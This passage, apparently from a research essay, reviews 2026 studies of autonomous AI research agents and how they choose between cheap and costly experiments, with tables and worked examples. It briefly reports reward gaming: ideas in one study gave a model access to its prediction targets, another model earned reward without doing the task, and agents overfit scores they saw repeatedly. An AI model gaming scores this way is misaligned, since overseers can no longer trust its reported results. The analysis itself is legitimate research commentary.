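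Kahn quotes Karpathy as expecting the leading laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and then promote the best ideas to "increasingly larger scales". Like any process that promotes only the best performers, this would still miss a good idea that does poorly in small models.

### Five minutes compared with two hours

Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, checked the five-minute test directly, with less encouraging results. The study adapted autoresearch to proteins and to drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, with English text for comparison. Wijaya also trained 20 randomly chosen designs on the drug-like molecules, first for five minutes and then for two hours. The five-minute and two-hour rankings had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

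If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that the short and long tests rank about 69% of pairs of designs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With only 20 designs, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8. Wijaya concludes that five-minute runs can identify large improvements but can't reliably rank designs of similar quality.

Two hours is 24 times as long as five minutes, so the increase was about the same as in the nanochat run. The results differ partly because the experiments tested different things. The nanochat agent kept changes that had already beaten a well-tuned model, whereas Wijaya ranked random designs against each other. Wijaya also kept the models small and the collection of molecules fixed. A model went through the collection about three times in five minutes, so two hours would have allowed about 70 passes. After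 that many passes, the ranking may depend mostly on which designs avoid memorising the data. Avoiding memorisation matters less for a language model with plenty of fresh text.

The keep-or-revert rule could also trap the agent in a poor line of work. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative called Arbor in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*. Arbor keeps several lines of research open and records what it learns from each. One of their six tasks was autoresearch, with 48 hours for each system. Arbor reduced the trained model's error by 6.4%, compared with 5.9% for Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same underlying model as Arbor but not its branching records, and 1.4% for the coding agent Codex.

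Keeping more branches open therefore helped only a little here. The final scores came from runs with two new random seeds, so they are less likely to be due to luck, but those runs had the same time limit as the search. Arbor also used the final test to decide which changes to accept, so its own score may be slightly too high.

Agents can also fit their work too closely to a score they see repeatedly. In another of the six tasks, Claude Code raised the score of a program for operating a computer terminal by 16.7 percentage points on the practice problems but by only 1.9 points on new ones. A fresh set of test questions might solve this problem, but a longer training run would not.

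### New designs and better settings

Kahn reports that critics of autoresearch said it had mostly rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better models and settings. The dispute is partly about whether agents change a model's architecture (its design) or only its hyperparameters (the settings that control training). An agent that only adjusted hyperparameters would be a poor substitute for a researcher. But testing an architecture change doesn't always take much compute, so this distinction is only a rough guide to streetlight bias.

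Wijaya's study had the best controls. Wijaya let one group of agents change anything and a second group change only hyperparameters, and compared both groups to random designs and the original model. The study ran 3,106 tests, with about 100 tests per search and three to five searches for each combination of method and data. The table divides the first group's gain into the part that tuning alone achieved and the part that came from being able to change the architecture as well.

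| Data | Total gain, in bits per byte | Share from tuning alone | Share added by architecture changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.030 | 19% | 81% |
| Molecules | 0.010 | 151% | −51% |
| Proteins | 0.010 | 6% | 94% |

On English text, architecture changes were clearly worthwhile even with five-minute tests. On molecules, agents that could only tune improved the model about 50% more than agents that could change everything. The paper's abstract gives a p-value of 0.001 for this advantage, but that value comes from comparing tuning with the unchanged model. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly, though the tuning group improved significantly faster. The original design was probably good enough for molecules, so the agents that could change everything wasted tests on altering it. The protein results were too close to show whether architecture changes were worthwhile.

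Wijaya also tried the agents' discoveries on the other kinds of data. All 41 lost less than 1%, which Wijaya counts as successful transfer. That threshold is generous, because the free agents' total gain on molecules was only about 1.7%. The test also didn't cover transfer from small models to large ones, since every model had about 8.6 million parameters.

A much larger collection of experiments seems to favour architecture even more strongly. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) examined 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. Li found that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and concluded that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

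The 94% doesn't show what the agents spent their time on. Suppose an agent tests two designs, one scoring about 60 and the other about 90, each with 500 learning rates that barely change the score. The choice of design would explain nearly all the variation, even though nearly all the tests only changed the learning rate. The figure also comes from only 838 experiments, spread very unevenly across designs. When Li compared equal numbers of experiments for each design, architecture explained 50%.

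In this study, choosing an architecture mostly meant picking one of six vision models that other researchers had already trained. The system saved each model's output in advance, so a test took only 3 to 10 minutes. The agents could therefore choose a design that had been very expensive to develop without paying that cost. Among experiments with the best vision model, the choice of the next component explained only 3.5% of the variation.

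Software faults also affected about 8,975 of the experiments. In one case, the program ignored the agents' choice of how to measure errors during training, and nobody noticed until a human investigated. Li provides some evidence that the agents chose well. After 50 tests, their best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choices. But elsewhere the paper gives 0.9245 as the best score of the entire project, without explaining the difference.

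In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a speciality, such as architecture, data or training schedules. The agents shared a record of results and worked on three tasks without human help once the search began. The first was to improve a language model that had to fit into 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight chips. The second was to raise the test score of a 12-layer nanochat model within a fixed training time, and the third was to train an image classifier faster.

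| Task | Before | After | Trials | Trials on architecture | Specialists on architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (bits per byte) | 1.081 | 1.072 | 900 | 11% | 1 in 10 |
| nanochat (test score) | 0.162 | 0.224 | 200 | 21% | 1 in 5 |
| Image classifier (seconds) | 26.4 | 25.1 | 97 | 21% | 1 in 5 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 13.1% were about architecture. This share closely follows the number of specialists the researchers had assigned to architecture, so it is poor evidence of what the agents preferred. Ning and colleagues treat 13.1% as a minimum because other specialists sometimes rewrote parts of the model.

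The largest gain was on nanochat. An agent noticed that the model was using a slow routine for attention and replaced it with a faster one. Later agents used the time this saved to train on more text. This was useful engineering, but the study didn't include a test on a larger model. Ning and colleagues report that the agents combined, transferred and repaired known techniques, and that none of their ideas was as original as the transformer. They also say this kind of research needs quick trials, because results have to arrive in time to guide the next proposal. The agents therefore effectively couldn't pursue ideas that needed long tests.

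In separate comparisons of 200 trials on the small language model, agents with the shared record found 16 improvements, while agents without it found three. Agents without the record also exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19% for agents with it. Agents may therefore waste some of their compute on failed tests more because of poor memory than because they lack good ideas.

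### What agents do when they can set the length of a test

In the autoresearch-style experiments, humans fixed the length of each test before the agent started, so a lack of long experiments in the logs isn't evidence that the agent preferred short ones. Humans also influenced the kinds of ideas the agents tried. Wijaya encouraged the free agents to try architecture changes, and Li required variety. In a second round of autoresearch on nanochat, the agent was newly instructed to look for ideas in a related project. The agent then added new architecture code as well as adjusting settings, and the leaderboard time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

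Restrictions on what an agent can edit may matter as much as restrictions on compute. The largest single improvement on the nanochat leaderboard up to March came from switching to a different training dataset, which a user had discovered. The switch cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, more than twice the percentage saving from the agent's two-day run. The rules of the public version of autoresearch would have prevented any agent from making that change, however much compute it had.

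*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes an experiment that gave agents more control over their tests. For about two weeks, Codex and Claude Code tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a target level. They could change the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model after each step) and related settings, but not the model or its training text. Tests had no time limit, and the score didn't count chip time. The agents completed about 10,000 runs using about 14,000 chip-hours, an average of 1.4 chip-hours per run.

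Even without a time limit, Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling. This can make a good method look bad, because models often improve a lot in that final stage. Claude listed four promising techniques and started with the one that was easier to try. It left another, NorMuon, for later, partly because the code was awkward. That suggests a preference for easy work, but not necessarily for tests that need little compute.

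The agents also rejected some methods without testing them properly, because they did not always adjust a new optimizer's basic settings first. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents abandoned some good ideas this way, such as SOAP, an optimizer they dropped in the first round. Versions of SOAP later appeared in both agents' best results, after other participants had worked on it. With more careful tuning in the first round, the agents might have kept SOAP without needing a larger model or a longer run.

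Claude eventually reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result. But when Prime Intellect required the agents to propose only new ideas, neither agent improved on the starting point. This shows they had trouble producing good original ideas, which is a different problem from avoiding expensive ones. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the earlier ones still helped. Removing some components improved the record by about 20 steps.

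These observations are the closest evidence here of what agents prefer, but they are informal. Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times. The agents also ran some jobs on idle chips that other users might need back, which could have made short runs more attractive. The model had 124 million parameters throughout, so the agents could decide how long to wait for a result but not whether to test an idea on a larger model. Not all agents stop too soon, since Claude Fable 5.1 stopped too late in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests.

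## One agent's ten weeks of architecture research

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that worked on one design problem for about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas in about 150 training jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The typical run took 2.5 hours and the longest took six days, whereas an autoresearch agent spends five minutes on each idea. Long runs on ImageNet accounted for most of the compute.

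The agent's task was to improve an unusual vision transformer. An ordinary vision transformer relates parts of a picture to each other, but this one could relate only channels, which are maps of where a single feature, such as an edge, appears in the picture. Convolutions mixed the neighbouring pixels. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because the agent couldn't rely on well-known recipes.

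For each experiment, the agent read its log of earlier results, proposed a single change, edited the program and submitted a training job. Like autoresearch, it kept the change only if the score improved. It ran one experiment at a time, so that each result had a clear cause. People wrote the brief, chose the datasets and decided when to move on to a harder problem. They also spent an hour or two a day watching for faults.

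### Early gains, a stall and a recovery

The agent began with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. It then moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds, and finally to ImageNet.

| Stage of the work | Experiments | Share of changes kept | Total gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first experiments | 6 | 67% | 22.85 |
| CIFAR-10, next experiments | 7 | 71% | 1.59 |
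| CIFAR-10, stall | 29 | 21% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, after literature access | 21 | 38% | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31 | 32% | 2.03 |
| ImageNet | 17 | 12% | 0.26 |

The first change gained 21.4 points, about 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10. It added a feedforward layer, a standard part of a transformer, to blocks that had none. The agent only had to change a setting, so the program presumably supported the layer already. The fast start therefore came at least as much from a weak starting design as from skilful research.

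During the stall, the agent still had 29 ideas, but 27 of them only adjusted settings. One of these adjustments, switching off two methods of altering the training images, produced more than two thirds of the stage's small gain.

The researchers then gave the agent access to papers and code repositories. At the same time, they let it change the code more freely and required it to cite a source for each idea or say that the idea was its own. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the average gain per experiment rose from about 0.03 points during the stall to 0.07. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the range of actions open to an agent matters more than anything else for long research projects. But an agent with more freedom to change the code will change it more often, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the literature from that of the new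 instructions.

Luck may also have contributed to the stall. The agent accepted gains as small as 0.01 percentage points, or one image out of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set, and the researchers did not rerun every accepted experiment with a new random seed. The agent could therefore have accepted a useless change because of a lucky score, then rejected a good idea because it didn't beat that score.

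The paper counts 18 ideas on ImageNet, but its list of results has 17. Only two succeeded, with gains of 0.14 and 0.12 points. Both adapted Linformer, a published method that simplifies attention by compressing part of the calculation. The final model also had 20% more parameters than the one the agent started with. All these comparisons used 100 passes through the training images. The team skipped the full 300-pass test of the final design because a gain of 0.26 points did not seem worth another week of chip time. This was the study's clearest decision to avoid an expensive test, and it was made by people rather than the agent. They were probably right.

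### Why the agent took small steps

Safdar and Saadeldin blame the agent's preference for small steps mainly on its rule of keeping a change only if it beats the current best. An agent following this rule, known as greedy hill-climbing, can get stuck on one design when reaching a better one would require first accepting a worse one.

Suppose a model scores 80%. A deeper model would score higher, but only if the agent also reduces the batch size, which on its own would slightly lower the original model's score.

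| Step | Change tested | Accuracy | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deeper model | 79% | Undo |
| 2 | Smaller batches, original depth | 79.5% | Undo |
| 3 | Both changes together | 83% | Keep |

The agent never gets to the third step, because it makes one change at a time and always starts from the best model so far. If it had kept the deeper model as a second branch, it could have trained it with smaller batches and reached 83%.

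Twenty possible changes make 190 such pairs, and an agent that tested them one after another, at 2.5 hours each, would need about 20 days. A laboratory short of compute has a good reason to judge each change on its own, even though it will miss some good combinations. An idea that needs several supporting changes therefore takes a lot of compute to test, even if each run is short.

In *GEAR*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this problem in autoresearch. Their agent tried a deeper model in its second experiment, but with large batches the model did not learn enough in five minutes. The agent kept it among a few alternatives. It later found that halving the batch size helped the original model, and at experiment 37 it returned to the deeper one, which now worked. The standard autoresearch agent added one layer but failed twice to add two, and it found no improvements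 in the last 50 of its 100 experiments. All three versions that kept several alternatives went on improving, although Jeddi and colleagues ran each version only once.

The greedy rule can work about as well as exploring several branches. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, giving each the same underlying AI model and 100 experiments per attempt. It measured improvement as a share of the possible range of scores. Autoresearch averaged 0.192, and the best agent that explored several branches averaged 0.193. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth where they seldom did, though Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks into these groups after seeing the results. They also built an agent that followed the greedy rule until it stalled and then opened several branches. It averaged slightly higher,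 at 0.208.

The ten-week run fits this pattern. The greedy rule worked well for the first 13 experiments, when small changes often helped, and poorly for the next 29.

### Caution after failure

The rule doesn't explain all of the agent's choices. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several cautious proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. It also kept returning to a few well-known papers. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute both habits to the agent itself.

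Their main example is the end of the ImageNet work. After the second success with Linformer, the agent tried five variations on the same method, and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a "fundamentally different operator family", but each time it proposed another variation. When it finally tried a different operation, accuracy was lower than with any of the five.

Given that last result, the agent may not have been too cautious. Its most damaging idea on ImageNet cut accuracy by 14.7 points, and the next experiment was one of the two successes. An agent that becomes more careful after a failure may simply be learning that bold ideas rarely work on this problem. To show that it was too careful, Safdar and Saadeldin would have to run the same agent under several rules and compare the results. They had one run of one agent on one problem, and they judged the influence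 of the rule and of the agent's own habits by reading the log.

Agents in other projects have behaved similarly. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that agents dropped a direction after one negative result and kept training with the same methods until a person repeatedly ordered them to explore. In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents settled on an approach too soon. The researchers then barred them from writing a paper in the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. These observations are also informal, but they make it less likely that the habit was peculiar to one run.

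This caution is different from avoiding tests that need a lot of compute. Within each stage, the researchers fixed the dataset and capped the model's size, so a bold design took roughly as much compute to test as a small adjustment. The agent did ignore a few suggestions in the brief that would have needed more compute, such as combining several models, repeating experiments with different seeds and learning from a larger model's answers. But it also ignored suggestions that need little extra compute, such as presenting the training examples in a better order. Safdar and Saadeldin think the agent just stayed close to whatever had worked last.

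### Settings that no longer fitted

When the agent moved to CIFAR-100, the model became nearly four times larger, but the agent kept training settings it had chosen for the smaller model. Three of those settings turned out to be wrong for the new problem.

| Technique | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Effect on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training pictures) | Removing it gained 0.68 points | Restoring it gained 0.77 |
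| Label smoothing (training the model to be less certain) | Removing it gained 0.13 | Restoring it gained 0.30 |
| Drop-path (randomly skipping parts of the network in training) | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it lost 0.60 |

More than half of the agent's gain on CIFAR-100 (1.07 of 2.03 points) came from restoring Mixup and label smoothing, which it had earlier decided to drop. It went back to these settings only after people told it to tune them again at the new scale.

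The dataset changed along with the model size. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures of each kind of object, and a large model with few examples is more likely to memorise them, which all three techniques help to prevent. The reversals are therefore good evidence that small-scale findings can mislead in a new setting, but they don't isolate the effect of scale. As with nanochat's batch size, the larger experiments revealed the mistakes.

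### Reserved budgets and parallel branches

Safdar and Saadeldin propose several changes to the rules, which they did not test and call hypotheses for future work. The rules could require the agent to try a completely new mechanism at regular intervals, however unlikely it thought success was. The agent could develop a few competing designs in parallel, and sometimes return to an old branch or combine two ideas that had failed separately. It could also record the scale and dataset behind each finding, and retest the most important ones when either changed.

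The researchers came close to trying a reserved budget. Before the ImageNet stage, they told the agent to propose bold structural ideas and check each one for novelty. That stage had the lowest success rate. This is only weak evidence against a reserved budget, since the problem was harder and the design had already been improved many times. Also, unlike a scientist whose grant allows time to recover from an early failure, the agent still had to discard any idea that failed its first test, so a bold idea that needed a second change had no better chance than before.

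Reserving a fixed share of the budget for bold experiments sacrifices much more progress while ordinary ideas are working than after they have stopped. During the stall, an average experiment gained 0.034 points. A bold experiment with a one-in-twenty chance of success would match that if a success were worth about 0.7 points, only slightly more than the 0.60 that the agent's best idea added after it gained access to the literature. In the seven experiments just before the stall, the average gain was 0.23 points, so a bold success would have had to be worth about 4.5 points. *PrimeScientist* (2026) tested a different flexible rule, which adjusts exploration to the remaining budget. The rule earned an average reward of 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the plan that looked best and 0.546 for choosing at random.

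The evidence for parallel branches is stronger. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at very different scores, because each run kept refining the kind of solution it had found early on. To address this, their program starts four copies of the agent and continues only the best one. Twice more during the run, it gives copies of that agent's files to four agents with no memory of the earlier conversation, and again keeps the best. By the published schedule, roughly half the budget goes to branches that the program later discards.

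Across 13 tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate shorter runs. Clearing the agent's memory helped nearly as much as branching. On 11 of the tasks, one long run scored 0.45, clearing the memory alone raised this to 0.55, branching alone to 0.57, and the two together to 0.71. An agent may therefore stick to a line of work because of its record of its own reasoning, even when no rule requires it to.

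Most of the 13 tasks were puzzles in programming and optimisation. On the task most like architecture research, designing a very small image classifier, the new method scored 0.572 and the best of four runs scored 0.560, which is nearly a tie. At the end of each round, the program chose the highest score, so any idea still behind at that point was lost. Cai and colleagues measured the budget by the text the agents read and wrote, not by the chip time their experiments used. This held cognitive labour equal between the methods, but a company with many automated researchers and few chips would need to know which method makes the best use of experiment compute.

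## A model trained on the results of its own research ideas

Some of the ten-week agent's caution came from rules that people wrote and could change. A preference that a model learns in training may be harder to remove. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn to propose better research ideas from the results of real experiments, and saw such a preference develop.

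Their system turns an idea written in ordinary language into a score. A language model writes ten versions of the code changes in parallel, and can revise a version up to twice if it doesn't merge into the original program. The system takes the first version that merges, runs the experiment on an available machine and records the result. If the code crashes, the idea gets no result.

The researchers set two problems. In the pre-training problem, each experiment trained a small language model from scratch for 25 minutes, and the score was 1 divided by the model's error in predicting unseen text. In the post-training problem, each experiment took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from general text and used reinforcement learning to teach it to solve maths problems within a fixed time. The score was the share of test problems it solved. Ideas could be anything from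 a new setting to a new training algorithm. The researchers locked the code that measured the scores, because in early trials some ideas had given the model access to the words it was supposed to predict.

### Ten rounds of search

Si and colleagues used the scores in two ways. In the first, evolutionary search, the model that proposed ideas stayed the same but was shown earlier results. It first proposed a batch of 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training. In the next round, half of its ideas had to combine the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the original program, and half had to be completely new. The share of combined ideas gradually rose in later rounds.

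| | Original program | Best idea from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: maths problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach a target error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in post-training came from students in a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The search beat it by 0.6 points, a margin small enough to be luck because the search's score is the highest of about 500 attempts. In pre-training, the best entry in a public speed contest was still about nine times as fast as the search's best recipe.

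Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found the best post-training recipe by the second round. It simplified the learning algorithm, then carefully tuned its settings. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped improving, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved for longer. The researchers also sorted the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code. The pre-training results are below. Lower error is better, and the original program's error was 3.255.

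| Model | Share of ideas that needed new code | Average error, settings | Average error, new code | Best error, settings | Best error, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Ideas that needed new code were worse on average than changes of settings for all three models, but the best of them matched or beat the best change of settings. This is partly because the models proposed many more ideas that needed new code, which gave more chances of an exceptional result. Still, someone who judged the two kinds by their averages would have given up the kind that produced the best recipes of GPT-5 and Opus.

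### A higher average and the same best

The second method, reinforcement learning, changes the model that proposes the ideas. Si and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an open model. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training, and the system tested them all. Training then reinforced the ideas that scored above average. An idea scored zero if its code crashed.

The average post-training score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and the average pre-training score rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best score in each round went up and down without clear improvement. By round 68, the pre-training run had tested about 8,700 ideas, more than ten times as many as a search did.

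Meanwhile, the ideas became much more alike. In pre-training, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. One replaced a standard method of rescaling the network's internal values with another, and the other averaged the network's weights over the course of training. These were not bad ideas, and Opus's best recipe also used weight averaging, but a laboratory learns little from testing the same two ideas repeatedly.

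The model also came to reason less before proposing an idea. In the first 20 rounds, ideas crashed more often after the longest reasoning than after the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to code, so the model learned to keep its reasoning short. Complicated ideas had also tended to crash during the searches, as when Sonnet proposed adding a component that predicts future rewards.

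The pre-training score penalized crashes heavily. A crash scored 0, an idea that ran but changed nothing scored 0.307 (1 / 3.255), and the best recipe from the search scored 0.318. The gap between a crash and a useless idea was therefore about 27 times the gap between a useless idea and the best recipe. A model that proposed only ideas as good as the best recipe would have needed 96% of them to run just to match the average score of a model whose useless ideas always ran.

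Fewer crashes could account for the whole rise in the pre-training average. If every idea that ran had only matched the original program, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. In post-training, good ideas raised the score much more. Ideas that scored 69.4% would have needed to run only 69% of the time to average as much as useless ideas that always ran. The best score did not improve in post-training either, so the scale of the scores can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

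Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem: showing the model earlier results, rewarding it for longer output, and penalising it for repeating ideas from the previous round. None clearly helped in the early rounds, so they stopped all three experiments early. The penalty kept the ideas varied while the average score rose about as fast as before, but the run was too short to show whether this variety would eventually have produced a better best idea.

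### Easy to code and cheap to run

All the experiments on a problem had the same number of chips and the same time limit, so the model gained nothing by choosing ideas that needed less compute. It learned instead to prefer ideas that were easy to get working. The time limit did put ideas that need longer training at a disadvantage, as in autoresearch, but people had set that limit, not the model. The researchers did not check whether the successful ideas would work in larger models.

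A preference for easy code should weaken as AI systems get better at coding. In tests before the training experiments, 84% of Sonnet's post-training ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote it. Training a model with GPT-5 writing the code would therefore have favored simple ideas much more strongly.

Better coding would not remove a preference for tests that need little compute. Developers could create that preference by penalizing compute use in the reward, or create the opposite preference by rewarding improvements without penalizing compute use. In the earlier table of two ideas, the 100-unit test has 50 times the expected improvement of the one-unit test, so a model trained without the penalty would learn to choose the 100-unit test every time.

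### A certain small gain and a rare large one

Training on the average score can favour safe ideas even if no code crashes. Suppose a safe idea always improves a model by 1 point, while a bold idea has a 5% chance of improving it by 10 points and otherwise does nothing. The laboratory tests several ideas of one kind, with independent results, and keeps only the best.

| | Safe ideas | Bold ideas |
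|---|---|---|
| Average gain per idea | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected best of 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Expected best of 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Expected best of 10 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Expected best of 128 | 1 | 9.99 |

A model trained on the average gain from its ideas would learn to propose safe ones. A laboratory that can run three or more tests should want bold ideas, because it can discard the failures, but safe ideas are better if it can run only one or two. Training on average gain therefore does the most harm where tests need little compute and a laboratory can run many, and it may be reasonable for experiments so large that a laboratory can run only one or two.

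### Rewarding the best result

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the reward to fit problems where only the best answer counts. They trained a model on one problem at a time and gave extra weight to its highest scores. With a division by β to keep the result on the same scale as the scores, their measure is:

V = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βR))

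R is the score of an attempt, and β sets how strongly high scores count. When β is close to zero, V is close to the average score, and as β grows, V approaches the best possible score. V is always 1 for the safe idea in the example. For the bold idea, V is 0.8 when β is 0.1 and 7.0 when β is 1, so a larger β would lead the model to choose the bold idea.

In one test, the model had to write a fast routine for a calculation on a GPU. With the new reward, its best routine took 1,203 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. When the model was trained on average reward, its best routine took 1,986 microseconds, barely better than the 2,061 the same system reached with no training. Letting the model build on earlier solutions mattered even more, because without that its best routine took 5,274 microseconds even with the new reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that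 more tuning might have improved the alternatives.

The method needs a computer to score every attempt on a continuous scale, so it can't yet handle research where an idea simply succeeds or fails, or where the result needs human judgement. It could also neglect promising ideas that score poorly at first. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a strong emphasis on high scores may cause this, and adds a bonus for steps that are surprising according to a learned predictor. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) instead encourages exploration where several slightly different versions of a model disagree. Both approaches encourage the model to try unfamiliar ideas, but surprise and disagreement are only rough signs that an idea is good.

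### Citations as a slower reward

Other researchers have tried to reward ideas for their influence on later work, though that influence takes years to appear. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model to judge which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. Training raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than any it had trained on. But those papers had had little time to collect citations, so this second test is weak evidence that the model can predict long-run influence. The team then used the model's judgments to train another model to propose ideas, and reports that these ideas had higher estimated impact than those of models without this training.

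Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, did something similar with computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. Three language models compared each new idea with a published one that had the same goal, and decided whether the new idea was impactful. The share judged impactful by majority vote rose from 30.7% to 51.7% after training, but one judge approved 82% of the trained model's ideas and another only 20%. One idea that Kale and colleagues give as a success claims "state-of-the-art performance" on two benchmarks, although it was only a proposal. The judges may have rewarded confident writing as well as good ideas.

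Rewards based on citations don't depend on automated experiments with short time limits, and they don't penalise ideas for being hard to code. But the training data contain only ideas that someone had the resources to test and publish. If researchers have neglected expensive experiments, a model trained on their citations may learn to neglect them too.

### Small experiments as training for large ones

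Training on small experiments can also prepare a model for large ones. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to choose settings for experiments too expensive to repeat many times. The settings covered model design, pre-training, reinforcement learning and the mixture of training text.

Guo and colleagues divided completed experiments into small, medium and large. In training, the agent saw the best settings from small experiments and chose settings for a medium one. In the final test, it saw results from medium experiments and chose settings for a large one. It had one to five attempts, and received each result within seconds from a table of experiments that had together used more than a million GPU-hours. The agent could therefore practise reasoning from one scale to the next without running experiments itself.

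The researchers measured regret, which is 0 for the best known settings and 1 for the worst. Training reduced the average regret of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.247 to 0.035.

| Training | Average regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.247 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.190 |
| Imitating successful attempts only | 0.144 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.035 |

Reinforcement learning alone often left the agent stuck with mediocre settings, much as it left Qwen3-30B with a few easy ideas. Training the agent to imitate successful attempts first gave it better starting points. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found a problem with pure reinforcement learning: the model learned to earn its reward without doing the task properly. That paper, too, started with worked examples instead. Si and colleagues did not try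 this, though they suggest that a lack of variety in their starting model may have contributed to its collapse into a few easy ideas.

Guo and colleagues rewarded the agent for all its attempts, not only the best one. This was less likely to cause harm with at most five attempts than it was with a batch of 128. They also gave the lowest possible reward to any agent that tried the same settings twice. Si and colleagues had no such penalty in their main run.

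In one example, the agent had to choose the learning rate for training a 536-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. Before its own training, the agent reasoned that more text called for a higher rate, and chose the highest one available. After its training, it also considered that larger models need lower rates, and chose a rate about a third as high. The result improved by only 0.67%, so a large drop in regret can mean a small gain in practice. GPT-3 took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as that experiment, so success here is weak evidence about frontier scale.

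The researchers also tested the effect of misleading small experiments by training the agent only on those whose best settings were the worst at the larger scale. The agent's choices got worse, but they recovered quickly once the training included some less misleading experiments. A rival method that did not reason in words had a regret of about 0.43 in the hardest version of the test. An agent can therefore learn how the best choice changes with scale if its training includes some examples of that change.

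People had already decided whether a large experiment was worth running, so these agents did not have to. The agents also chose from a fixed list of settings and never proposed ideas of their own. Si and colleagues let their model propose ideas, but they trained and tested it on the same problem, so their experiment can't show whether the model would also choose easy ideas in open-ended research. Researchers could test this by giving the model, both before and after training, a new problem and a fixed amount of compute to divide between small and large tests.

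## When taking cheap ideas first lowers long-run progress

The earlier table of two hypothetical ideas showed which test gains more from the next unit of compute. A laboratory makes that choice repeatedly, and whether the order matters depends on how its ideas affect one another. Extending the example over ten periods, with illustrative numbers, shows when starting with the ideas that need the least compute lowers long-run progress.

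Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute in each period. It has 3,000 ideas that take 1 unit each to test, and more ideas that take 100 units each than it can test. For simplicity, assume that every batch of tests brings exactly its average gain and that gains add up instead of compounding.

One period of cheap tests: 1,000 tests × 2% chance × 0.5% gain = 10%

One period of costly tests: 10 tests × 10% chance × 5% gain = 5%

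### If the two kinds of idea are independent

Suppose testing one kind of idea doesn't affect the gains from the other. The laboratory can test all its cheap ideas in three periods and spend the other seven on expensive ones, for a total improvement of 3 × 10% + 7 × 5% = 65%. The opposite order gives the same total. Taking cheap ideas first is still better if early improvements are useful, because the laboratory has improved by 30% after three periods instead of 15%, and it stays ahead until the tenth.

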